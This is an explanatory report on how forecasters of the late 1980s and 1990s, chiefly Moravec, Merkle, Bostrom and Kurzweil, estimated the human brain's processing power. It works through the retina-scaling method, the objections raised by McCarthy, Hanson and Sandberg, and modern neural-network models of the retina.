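# How forecasters of the late 1980s and 1990s estimated the brain's processing power

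## What the forecasters wanted to measure, and why

In the late 1980s and 1990s, several writers on artificial intelligence asked when computers would match the human brain if they kept getting faster. Computer speed had grown steadily for so long that they felt able to extrapolate the trend. To predict a date, they also needed to estimate the brain's processing power in the same units as a computer's. Between 1988 and 1999, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each published such an estimate. Their estimates ranged from about ten trillion to about a hundred thousand trillion operations per second.

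*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) sets out the reasoning in its simplest form. It estimates the capacity of the brain, projects processor speed forward by Moore's law, and calculates how long computers will take to reach the estimate. Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, though he thought the latest data pointed to twelve. At that pace, an error in the brain estimate changes the date little, so forecasters needed only a roughly correct order of magnitude. Bostrom estimated that raising his upper figure tenfold would delay the corresponding date by only three to five years.

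Moravec also wanted the figure because of an argument he made in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued that AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to their developers. If so, an estimate of the brain's processing power would show where on that trend AI would reach human performance.

### Neurons, synapses and pulses

The brain's signalling cells are neurons, and both Moravec and Bostrom put their number at about 100 billion. The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts lower than outside. When the neuron fires, sodium ions rush in, the voltage briefly rises above zero, and this change travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, as a nerve impulse, or pulse. A neuron's pulses are much alike, so most of the information lies in whether and when the cell fires.

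The axon carries the pulse to synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. At most of them, the pulse releases a small amount of chemical transmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The cell fires if the combined effect of all its synapses raises its voltage far enough. Moravec assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, a thousand for every neuron, and thought that most of its memory lay in their adjustable strengths.

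A neuron's firing rate is the number of pulses it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Moravec said a neuron can produce 1,000 pulses per second. The average rate over the whole brain is far lower, and the forecasters disagreed about it. A synaptic event is the arrival of one pulse at one synapse, and several of the estimates are essentially counts of these events.

### Instructions, MIPS and FLOP/s

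A computer runs a program as a long series of small instructions. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec's examples were adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. Engineers of the period rated machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. For scientific machines they preferred FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts only arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Most later estimates of the brain's processing power use FLOP/s.

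Moravec's 1998 survey of computer vision described what programs could do at different processing speeds. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS it could follow complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be adequate for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. He had no experiments above 10,000 MIPS, so he had to extrapolate from there to the brain.

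The forecasters wrote these large numbers as powers of ten, so a million is 10^6 and a trillion is 10^12. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten, an increase of one order of magnitude. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^8 times 10^6, or 10^14, instructions per second. This notation makes disagreements look smaller than they are, because 10^17 looks close to 10^13 but is ten thousand times as large.

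A brain has no instruction set, so forecasters used a looser unit, operations per second (ops). Depending on the estimate, an operation could be a computer instruction, an addition, or a pulse crossing a synapse. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) acknowledged that neither MIPS nor millions of FLOP/s seemed quite appropriate for a brain and that the subject needed a new unit.

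### Moravec's first estimate

Moravec had been working on the problem since the early 1970s, when he was a student at Stanford writing programs to judge distance from pairs of camera images. The computer he used, a PDP-10, executed about a million instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that it was far too slow to do even this in real time. Matching a whole nervous system would take still more power. To find out how much more, he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain and compared it with switching in computer circuits. He got roughly 10^12 ops and first wrote up the figure in 1974.

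Two years later he laid out the calculation step by step in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He wanted a measure that would apply equally to neurons and transistors, and he took one from information theory. Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds. Its processing power is then

power = log2(N) / t

in bits per second. If an observer can predict the next state with certainty, N is 1 and the power is zero, which is why a rock does not count as a computer.

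For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change about once a millisecond. Together they have 2^(40 billion) possible states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion, so the neurons can hold 40 billion bits, and dividing by one millisecond gives 4×10^13 bits per second.

The PDP-10 took about a microsecond to execute an instruction, and in that time could select any of 2^27 combinations of instruction, register and memory location. That is 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec reduced the figure to 8.5 million because many different orderings of the same instructions produce the same result. The brain is then 1.5 to 5 million times as powerful as a PDP-10, depending on which figure is used. Moravec put the ratio at about a million, which, at a million instructions per second for each machine, gives 10^12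 instructions per second for the brain.

Moravec admitted that the assumptions were "not unassailable", and the weakest part is arguably the measure itself. It gives a high score to any system that could enter many different states, whether or not the changes accomplish anything, so a large bank of lamps flickering at random would score well. He tried to address this by assuming that evolution uses neurons reasonably efficiently, since wasted cells consume energy. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many of the possible state changes do useful work.

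The 1976 essay also compared the PDP-10 with the human visual system. Moravec supposed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to each million-point image and processes ten images a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this factor to 100,000, reasoning that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every image. His later work on the retina grew out of this kind of comparison.

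### McCarthy's objection

Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy traced the idea to a symposium where speakers compared the computer and the brain, but he did not think the comparison showed that AI needed bigger machines.

Within three weeks of the essay's date, McCarthy wrote a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already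 known, and McCarthy called this "simply false". He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

McCarthy's sharpest point used Moravec's own arithmetic. A slow computer can still finish a job if it has enough time. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should have been able to process a single picture fully in under two days. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. If brute force could solve vision, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture.

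This is a good objection, and the essay only partly answers it. Moravec argued there that plentiful computing speeds up research because people can test rival schemes and use the results to improve them. Someone who waits two days for each picture will not try many schemes. But this argument is that faster machines help people find the missing ideas, which is a weaker claim than that people already had those ideas.

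Neither man changed his view much. Moravec remembered McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person at a task, its programmers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently.

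In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) tried to explain why the opposing view was popular. He wrote that AI's pioneers had worried openly about the size of their machines. He thought their successors dropped the subject out of wishful thinking and a fear that raising it would make the field look impractical and cost it funding, though he was describing the motives of people he disagreed with. He gave a more substantial reply in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), where he allowed that the idea that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and a machine has to process all of it in time to act.

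The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt about Moravec's 1998 paper. Moravec had shown that progress in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition kept pace with hardware. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computing speed limited progress there. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked encoded knowledge, and Moravec's examples did not show that faster machines would help with those problems. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and stored knowledge. When pressed again, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power, but he still thought that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions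 of 1998.

Some researchers have since come to share Moravec's emphasis on computing power. New Savanna (2026) quotes one who had spent months on elaborate hand-designed systems, then saw a simpler one outperform them in 2021 by using far more computing in training. The researcher found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 essay. This experience bears on whether computing power matters, but it doesn't help determine whether a brain is equivalent to 10^12 operations per second or 10^17.

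### Three methods and five results

By the time of the exchange with Hanson, Moravec had given up the switching count. He told another reviewer, Anders Sandberg, that a system's wiring can greatly affect how much useful computation its switching yields. "It is the final computation that matters," he wrote, "not the fuss in doing it." He had already changed his approach in *Mind Children*, published by Harvard University Press in 1988, where he estimated the computing power a machine would need to do the retina's job and then scaled that up to the whole brain. This report calls this the retina method. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, restated the book's result as ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, or ten thousand of the leading supercomputers of the day.

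Others still relied on counting, but they counted synapses instead of neurons. The synapse-count method multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by the number of operations assigned to each synaptic event. The energy method divides the brain's power consumption by the energy of one basic neural operation to get the maximum number of such operations the brain can perform each second. Merkle described all three methods together in *Foresight Update*, the newsletter of a nanotechnology institute.

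Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil published their estimates outside neuroscience journals. Bostrom's 1998 paper appeared in a journal of futures studies. Moravec's revised estimate came out the same year in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, since renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and in his second book, *Robot*, from Oxford University Press. Kurzweil gave his figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book for general readers. Hanson complained that Moravec's paper read like a chapter of a popular book, and Moravec agreed that it was one.

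| Author and year | Operations per second | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Retina |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | Retina, synapse count and energy |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Retina |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Retina (low end), synapse count (high end) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | Synapse count |

The rows are not fully independent. Bostrom took his low figure from Moravec, whose 1998 paper he had invited, according to the publication list on Moravec's web page, *Hans P. Moravec*. Merkle compared his own retina calculation with the one in *Mind Children* and thanked Moravec for answering his questions. The rows also give the power needed for different tasks. Moravec's 10^14 is enough to run very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, while Bostrom's 10^17 is enough to simulate every neuron individually.

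## How much computing the retina's work was thought to need

Moravec chose the retina because researchers could describe what it does more exactly than they could for almost any other brain tissue. A physiologist can show an animal a picture, record the pulses that leave along the optic nerve, and work out what the retina's cells did to the image. Engineers had also written programs that processed camera images in similar ways, so Moravec could count the instructions those programs used.

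### From light to the optic nerve

The human retina is a thin, transparent sheet at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998) explained in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that it has about 100 million neurons of five main kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal cells, which spread widely sideways, and narrower bipolar cells, which carry the signal inward. Amacrine cells link the bipolar cells to one another. Ganglion cells collect the results, and their axons form the optic nerve. The nerve has about a million fibres, so on average a hundred neurons contribute to each one.

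Each ganglion cell responds to light in a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. In many of these cells, light in the centre of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. These cells respond weakly to an evenly lit patch, however bright, and strongly when an edge lies near the centre of the field. Horizontal cells help to produce this opposition between centre and surround by feeding signals back to their neighbours with the sign reversed. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) traced this circuit in human tissue in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*.

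Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so an optic nerve that carried every brightness value would carry mostly redundant information. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, review theory that derives the centre-surround pattern from this redundancy. Reducing the redundancy matters because signals from about 100 million light-sensitive cells have to pass through a million fibres.

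Other ganglion cells respond to changes over time. A direction-selective cell, for example, fires when something crosses its patch in one direction but hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. Moravec summarised the retina's whole output as "a million edge and motion detections".

### A hundred instructions, counted out

To make one of these comparisons, a program might, for example, use a square of 7 by 7 pixels from a camera image. The middle 3 by 3 pixels are the centre, and the other 40 are the surround. The program averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.

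Suppose every pixel has a brightness of 90. Both averages are 90 and the difference is zero. Then a dark object covers the two right-hand columns, and those 14 pixels drop to 10. The centre still averages 90. The surround has 26 pixels at 90 and 14 at 10, which add up to 2,480, and dividing by 40 gives 62. The difference is now 28, which the program counts as an edge if its threshold is 10.

| Step | Instructions |
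|---|---|
| Fetch the 49 brightness values from memory | 49 |
| Add up the 9 centre values | 8 |
| Add up the 40 surround values | 39 |
| Divide each total to get an average | 2 |
| Subtract one average from the other | 1 |
| Compare the difference with the threshold | 1 |
| Total | 100 |

The total of 100 instructions depends on the size of the patch. By the same count, a 5 by 5 patch takes 52 instructions and a 9 by 9 patch takes 164. Real code needs additional instructions to step through memory. A hundred is a fair figure for straightforward code, but neighbouring patches overlap, so a program that reuses its running totals can use only a dozen or so arithmetic steps per pixel.

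Detecting change takes about the same amount of computing. The program stores the centre's average from the previous image and subtracts it from the new one. If the dark object slides over the whole centre, the average falls from 90 to 10, a change of 80. Finding the direction of movement also requires checking what happened in neighbouring patches a moment earlier, which adds a few steps.

### Moravec's billion and Merkle's ten billion

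Moravec assumed one detection for each fibre of the optic nerve and ten complete images per second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS. Merkle used the same kind of product. He assumed that a typical centre-surround computation takes about 100 "analog adds", meaning additions of continuously varying quantities, and that each ganglion cell's output needs a fresh computation 100 times a second:

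1,000,000 fibres × 100 additions × 100 per second = 10^10 additions per second

The first two factors are the same in both products, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the update rate. An analog addition is not quite the same as a computer instruction, but neither man was estimating precisely enough for the difference to matter. In the worked example, only about half the instructions are additions, so 100 additions would cover a patch of about 10 by 10 pixels.

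*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that Moravec's reason in *Mind Children* for using ten images per second was that people can no longer tell separate images apart at about that rate. Moravec acknowledged that people can still see a light flicker until it reaches about 50 flashes a second. In his 1976 essay, he had attributed this to "special operators" and left it out of the calculation.

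A computer that had to preserve the fastest visible flicker would need more than ten images a second. To capture 50 flashes a second, it would have to sample at least 100 times, once for each bright phase and once for each dark one. Merkle also used a rate of 100, although he didn't give this argument for it. Ten images a second is reasonable for recognising what is in a scene, while 100 is closer to what the optic nerve can carry. Neither calculation shows which rate a machine needs.

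The figure of 100 instructions came from Moravec's own work on robot vision. According to Carlsmith, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that edge and motion operations in that work took about 100 calculations each. His 1976 essay gives a similar measurement for subtracting the local average from each pixel of a 256 by 256 picture, which is essentially the centre-surround calculation. Tightly written code on the PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds, or about 150 microseconds per pixel. The machine executed about one instruction per microsecond, so each pixel took roughly 150 instructions.

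Merkle got his figures in a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher at Stanford. Moravec had also worked on vision at Stanford, and he thanked Binford in the 1976 essay. The two estimates probably draw on the same small pool of experience, so their agreement on 100 is weak evidence that the number is right.

Moravec later raised his estimate of the computing needed for each detection. *Ripples and Puddles* gives "over 100 calculations", and by the end of the same year Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put a well-coded detection at "a few hundred computer instructions". At ten million detections a second, 300 instructions each would make 3,000 MIPS. He still described the retina as worth "over 1,000 MIPS", though a threefold difference is small for estimates in this field.

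Moravec's estimate of a billion instructions per second, divided among the retina's 100 million neurons, allows ten instructions per neuron per second. No program could imitate the individual neurons with so few instructions, but his estimate covered only the computing needed to reproduce their combined output.

### Whether edges and motion are the whole job

In the 1998 commentary to which Hanson contributed, the reader Paul Hughes objected that Moravec had ignored the elaborate structures inside each neuron. Moravec replied that his comparison started from what the whole retina does, not from its neurons, and that a 1,000-MIPS computer could do similar things to a high-definition television image. The method would therefore account for every relevant mechanism, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

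The reply is sound but incomplete. If some process inside a neuron contributes to vision, its effect must show up in the pulses that leave the eye, and a program that reproduces the useful content of those pulses has accounted for it. But Moravec needed a complete list of what the pulses convey, and edges and motion were not quite all of it. His 1976 essay had already mentioned curvature and orientation among the things that cells in and near the retina compute.

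Biologists have since added a good deal. Carlsmith lists several retinal computations that go beyond edge and motion detection:

- Ganglion cells partly make up for the delay in the light-sensitive cells, so that their response to a moving object does not simply trail behind it.
- After a regular series of flashes, some cells respond when the next flash fails to arrive.
- The retina adjusts its sensitivity to the prevailing light, which varies over about nine orders of magnitude in a day, while a neuron's firing rate covers only about two.
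- It suppresses signals during the rapid eye movements that sweep the image across it.

The number of known ganglion cell types has also grown. Researchers have long recognised about 18 types in primates by anatomy and physiology, according to the review *Human pluripotent stem cell-derived retinal ganglion cells*. Virgili and Marre give 23 to 32 for the macaque monkey. The *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina*, which sorts cells by the genes they use, confirms 45 types and splits two of them further. The mouse types catalogued in *Eyewire II* include a "local edge detector", cells tuned to direction, cells tuned to orientation and several types containing melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment. Some ganglion cells contribute little to vision itself and help set the size of the pupil, according to *In Vitro retinal ganglion cell differentiation and enrichment under the scope*.

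These counts of types do not by themselves raise Moravec's estimate, because all the types share the same million fibres and he had already counted each fibre once. His total rises only if some fibres need much more than 100 instructions per update. If 5% of them needed ten times as many, the total would rise by less than half, and if they needed a hundred times as many, it would be about six times as large.

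Kim and colleagues reconstructed the neurons and synapses in a small block of the human fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Three types made up more than 95% of the 599 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output. About 90% were midget cells, 4% were parasol cells and 2% were small bistratified cells, a type that compares blue with yellow in the macaque. The midget cells included 256 that respond to light and 280 that respond to dark. A program that keeps the sign of its centre-surround difference would get both responses from one calculation, so Moravec's count of a million separate detections may even be too high here.

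The fovea is unusual, though. It is barely a millimetre wide, and the block lacked more than 20 ganglion-cell types seen towards the edges of the retina in monkeys and humans. The wiring also doesn't show how complicated each cell's response is.

The more serious problem for the estimate is that ganglion cells do more than the worked example does. The example adds up brightness values and takes a difference. Physiologists long modelled ganglion cells in much the same way, with one weighted sum and a rule that the cell doesn't fire if the result is negative. Virgili and Marre report that such models do well with simple laboratory stimuli but fail with natural scenes, in primates as well as in other animals. Some ganglion cells respond to detail finer than their own centre. The program in the worked example would miss very fine light and dark stripes, because they would average out to nearly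 the same brightness in the centre and the surround.

A model can detect the stripes if it first processes many small parts of the patch separately, discards the negative results and then adds up the rest. This works for flashed still photographs, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three such layers. Each layer adds work, but a program can share the early layers among neighbouring cells, so the extra layers alone needn't multiply the computing required by thousands.

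### The cost of predicting a real retina's pulses

Neuroscientists now fit artificial neural networks to recordings from ganglion cells. These networks take in a film and predict how strongly each cell will fire from moment to moment. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, clearly beat the single-sum models and predicted firing almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allows. Natural scenes required a richer set of filters than random flicker did.

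Carlsmith gives the computing needed to run two such networks. The first, published by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, has three layers and predicts the responses of salamander ganglion cells to images of 50 by 50 pixels. They calculated that it needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s for a single cell. The early layers do nearly all of that computation and can be shared by every cell, so predicting 2,500 cells together would take only about 2.2×10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith used the per-cell figure from this larger group, but admitted that he had no clear way to choose the number of cells.

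The second network, published by Batty and colleagues in 2017, predicts the responses of primate retinal cells and feeds some of its earlier results back into each new step. Carlsmith himself estimated that it performs about 10^5 floating-point operations for every 0.83 milliseconds of film. He was unsure how many cells could share that work and assigned it all to one, which gives about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell.

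For a million ganglion cells, the two networks would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, while Moravec had estimated 10^9. Splitting each figure into work per update and updates per second shows where they differ.

| Estimate | Operations per cell per update | Updates per second | Whole retina, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 | 10 | 10^9 |
| Merkle | 100 | 100 | 10^10 |
| Three-layer network, 2019 | about 10^5 | 100 | 10^13 |
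| Recurrent network, 2017 | about 10^5 | about 1,200 | 10^14 |

Both networks do about a thousand times as much arithmetic per update as Moravec or Merkle allowed for. The rest of the gap comes from a difference in update rate, which also separated the two older estimates.

Part of the extra arithmetic reflects a harder task, since the networks have to predict the firing of particular cells, whereas Moravec wanted to know whether an edge or a movement was present. The networks still don't capture everything a retina does. Carlsmith notes that researchers trained them on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and that they leave out adaptation to changing light. The three-layer network's predictions had a correlation of just over 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. A full replica might need more computing, though adaptation might not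 add much. The retina researcher Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture it.

There are also good reasons to think that the networks use more computation than necessary. Their designers wanted accurate predictions and had no particular need to limit computation. Carlsmith compares them with EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. At ten images a second it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. That is half what the three-layer retina network needs, for an image with twenty times as many pixels, and the program must do something like edge detection before it can name the object. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. Carlsmith found it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted should raise the computation needed by four or five orders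 of magnitude, and treated the network figures as only weak evidence for a higher estimate.

A cruder calculation, made by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar in 2010, falls near the low end. He assumed that each retinal synapse needs at least one multiplication about 12 times a second. With roughly a billion synapses in the retina, this gives about 10^10 operations per second, the same as Merkle's figure. Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar offered little justification for the assumption, so the match may be a coincidence.

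*Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) describes a retina model that needs little enough computation to run on a camera chip that computes inside its pixels. The model has three stages, one of which adjusts to local contrast, and it ends in simple units that fire pulses. It leaves out much of the cellular detail but follows changing light better than the older single-sum models do. This supports Moravec's view that a short chain of filters can do much of the retina's work, but it doesn't show that such a chain can do all of it.

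Network models of the retina still miss a good deal. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the predictions for 36 recorded cells had a median correlation of 0.42 with the cells' average responses to natural scenes, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. The best cell reached 0.85 before the correction, so a network can predict one cell very well and another poorly.

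A network can also predict the right output through the wrong mechanism. Virgili and Marre describe one that reproduced the retina's response to a missing flash. Its makers inferred from how it worked that several types of bipolar cell were responsible, but later research pointed to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. A biologist would consider this a serious failure, but it hardly matters for Moravec's purpose, since he needed a program with the same output, whether or not it worked like a retina.

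On this evidence, 10^9 is probably too low for the retina's whole output to the brain, and 10^14 is probably far more than an efficient program would need. A more direct test would be to take a network that predicts ganglion cell activity well and shrink it until its predictions get worse. In 2020 Carlsmith asked for such experiments, with an emphasis on efficient models, because researchers had too little data to say how large a network must be to reach a given accuracy.

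## From the retina to the whole brain

Forecasters estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying an estimate for the retina by a scale factor, the number of retinas whose combined computing would equal the brain's. Moravec estimated the retina's processing power at about 10^9 operations per second, so a scale factor of 1,000 gives 10^12 for the brain and a factor of 100,000 gives 10^14. Measuring the scale factor directly would require already knowing how much computing the brain does, so forecasters compared something they could measure in both organs and assumed that computing rises in proportion to it.

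A comparison by neuron count assumes that the average neuron in the brain does as much useful computing as the average neuron in the retina. A comparison by volume assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much as a cubic millimetre of retina, however many neurons each contains. Mass gives nearly the same answer as volume, since a cubic centimetre of nervous tissue weighs about a gram.

### How ten trillion became a hundred trillion

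Moravec's total rose from 10^13 in *Mind Children* to 10^14 ten years later, while his figure for the retina stayed at 10^9, so the scale factor rose from 10,000 to 100,000. Moravec explained in 2004 that he had first extrapolated by neuron count. For *Robot* he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The earlier figure of 10^13 operations per second is hard to reproduce from that explanation. By Moravec's usual figures, the brain's hundred billion neurons are 1,000 times the retina's hundred million, and 1,000 retinas need only 10^12 operations per second. He did not explain the other factor of ten in 2004. He may have assumed 10^12 neurons, the top of the range that others quoted at the time. Or he may have compromised between 1,000 by neuron count and 100,000 by volume, since 10,000 lies halfway between them in powers of ten. Either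 assumption would give 10^13.

Writers also disagree about what the 1988 total was. Carlsmith says *Mind Children* gave 10^14 calculations per second, but Moravec gave 10^13 when he cited the book in 1991 and again in 2004. He is unlikely to have made the same tenfold mistake about his own book twice, so 10^13 is almost certainly right.

The confusion may come from a change of units. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, a post to an online discussion group on AI, took a figure of 10^14 *bits* per second from pages 64 and 65 of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). This makes sense because Moravec still rated machines by the information in each instruction, as he had in 1976, when an instruction came to about 8.5 bits. At that rate, 10^13 instructions per second carry 8.5×10^13 bits per second, or about 10^14.

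Nagle's choice of unit affected how much hardware he thought was needed to match the brain. He assumed that one floating-point operation produces 64 bits of new information, so his estimate for the brain was only 1.6 trillion FLOP/s. He calculated that a machine with about 8,000 newly announced Motorola chips could supply this for $32 million. Ten trillion operations per second would have required 50,000 of the chips.

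Merkle also scaled by neuron count, but he gave a range. He put the retina at 10^8 nerve cells and the brain at between 10^10 and 10^12, so his scale factor ran from 100 to 10,000. Multiplying his retina figure of 10^10 operations per second by this factor gave 10^12 to 10^14 for the whole brain. He considered this to be in good agreement with Moravec, whose total of 10^13 is the middle of Merkle's range. But Merkle's retina figure was ten times Moravec's 10^9, and his middle scale factor of 1,000 was a tenth of Moravec's 10,000, so the two differences happen to cancel.

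### How large a retina is

Moravec's scaling by volume depends on the retina being 100,000 times smaller than the brain. His 1998 paper describes the retina as "less than a centimeter square and a half-millimeter thick". A sheet one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that. For the ratio to reach 100,000, a square retina of that thickness would have to be about 5.5 millimetres across, which is consistent with Moravec's description but only just over half a centimetre.

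Moravec later scaled up from the retina to the brain by mass. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* reproduces, he counted only the retina's processing circuitry, which he put at 0.02 gram. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, and Moravec again rounded his estimate for the whole brain up to 10^14.

A real human retina is much larger than this. It lines more than half the inside of the eyeball. *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* models the eye as a sphere with a radius of 12 millimetres and calculates that the retina extends across about 243 degrees of it. The area of a cap of that size is

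2π × 12² × (1 − cos 121.3°) = about 1,400 square millimetres

or 14 square centimetres. The true area is probably nearer 12, because the sphere represents the outside of the eye and the retina lies about a millimetre further in.

*Macular retinal and choroidal thickness in unilateral relentless placoid chorioretinitis*, a study of a rare eye disease, reports an average thickness of 0.30 millimetres across the central retina of the patients' healthy eyes. Moravec's figure of half a millimetre was therefore somewhat too high, and his area was far too small. An area of 14 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.30 millimetres give a volume of about 0.41 cubic centimetres and a scale factor of about 3,600. The retina is thinner towards its edges, and if it averages 0.2 millimetres over 12 square centimetres, the factor is about 6,000.

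With realistic measurements, the volume method gives a retina-to-brain scaling factor about 15 to 30 times smaller than Moravec's. Using his estimate of 10^9 operations per second for the retina, the whole brain comes to between 4×10^12 and 6×10^12 operations per second, which is less than the 1988 total he was revising upwards.

| Basis of comparison | Scale factor | Whole brain, if the retina needs 10^9 |
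|---|---|---|
| Neurons: 10^11 against 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Neurons: 10^12 against 10^8 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Volume: Moravec's stated ratio | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Mass: 0.02 gram of circuitry | 75,000 | 7.5×10^13 |
| Volume: retina 1 cm square, 0.5 mm thick | 30,000 | 3×10^13 |
| Volume: measured retina | about 3,600 to 6,000 | about 4×10^12 to 6×10^12 |

The correction also weakens his reason for abandoning neuron counts. A volume ratio of 100,000 and a neuron ratio of 1,000 imply that the brain has 100 times as much tissue per neuron as the retina. Using measurements of the retina, the ratio is only about four to six. Brain neurons may still be larger on average, but the difference is too small to account for a large change in the total.

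Counting only the retina's processing circuitry would not justify Moravec's figure of 0.02 gram. Spread over 14 square centimetres, that much tissue would make a layer about 0.014 millimetres thick, roughly the width of one cell body. The circuitry includes four kinds of neuron and the connections between them, which cannot fit into so thin a layer. If the circuitry took up a third of the retina's measured thickness, the scale factor would be about 11,000 and the total would return to 10^13.

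The Foresight Institute post points out that much of the brain consists of bundles of wiring, which the retina mostly lacks. Someone who leaves out the retina's light-sensitive cells because they do no processing should arguably leave out the brain's long-distance wiring too, which would lower the brain-to-retina ratio again. For this and other reasons, the post reduces Moravec's total by up to tenfold, to between 10^13 and 10^14.

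Even so, 4×10^12 is not the best estimate for the brain, because the figure of 10^9 for the retina was probably too low. Merkle's figure of 10^10, multiplied by the measured volume ratio, gives about 4×10^13. Moravec's errors about the retina's computing and its size pushed his total in opposite directions.

### Sandberg's objections

Sandberg, who reviewed Moravec's 1998 paper alongside Hanson, thought its estimates of brain capacity looked fairly robust overall but questioned the scale factor. He doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. It is highly optimised and repeats much the same circuit throughout, so it might be a poor guide to tissue that does less uniform work.

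Sandberg was also concerned about the retina's shape. A retina has to be flat to receive an image, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power than its size suggests. For these reasons, he thought it was not sensible to compare the two by volume.

He thought Moravec's factor of 100,000 was a slip. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, he wrote, so it is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

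The neuron ratio that Sandberg cited, 1,000 to 10,000, supports a lower total than Moravec's 100 million MIPS. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives one million to ten million MIPS for the brain, so Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large by neuron count. Sandberg may have had other grounds for expecting a higher total. His point about three-dimensional tissue suggests one, and his separate estimate from cortical columns gave 10^10 MIPS.

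Moravec did not mention the reversed sign in his reply. He agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer equivalents for it. He defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large because both require the same materials and metabolism. Evolution should therefore have maximised the useful computing in a given volume, whatever the number of cells.

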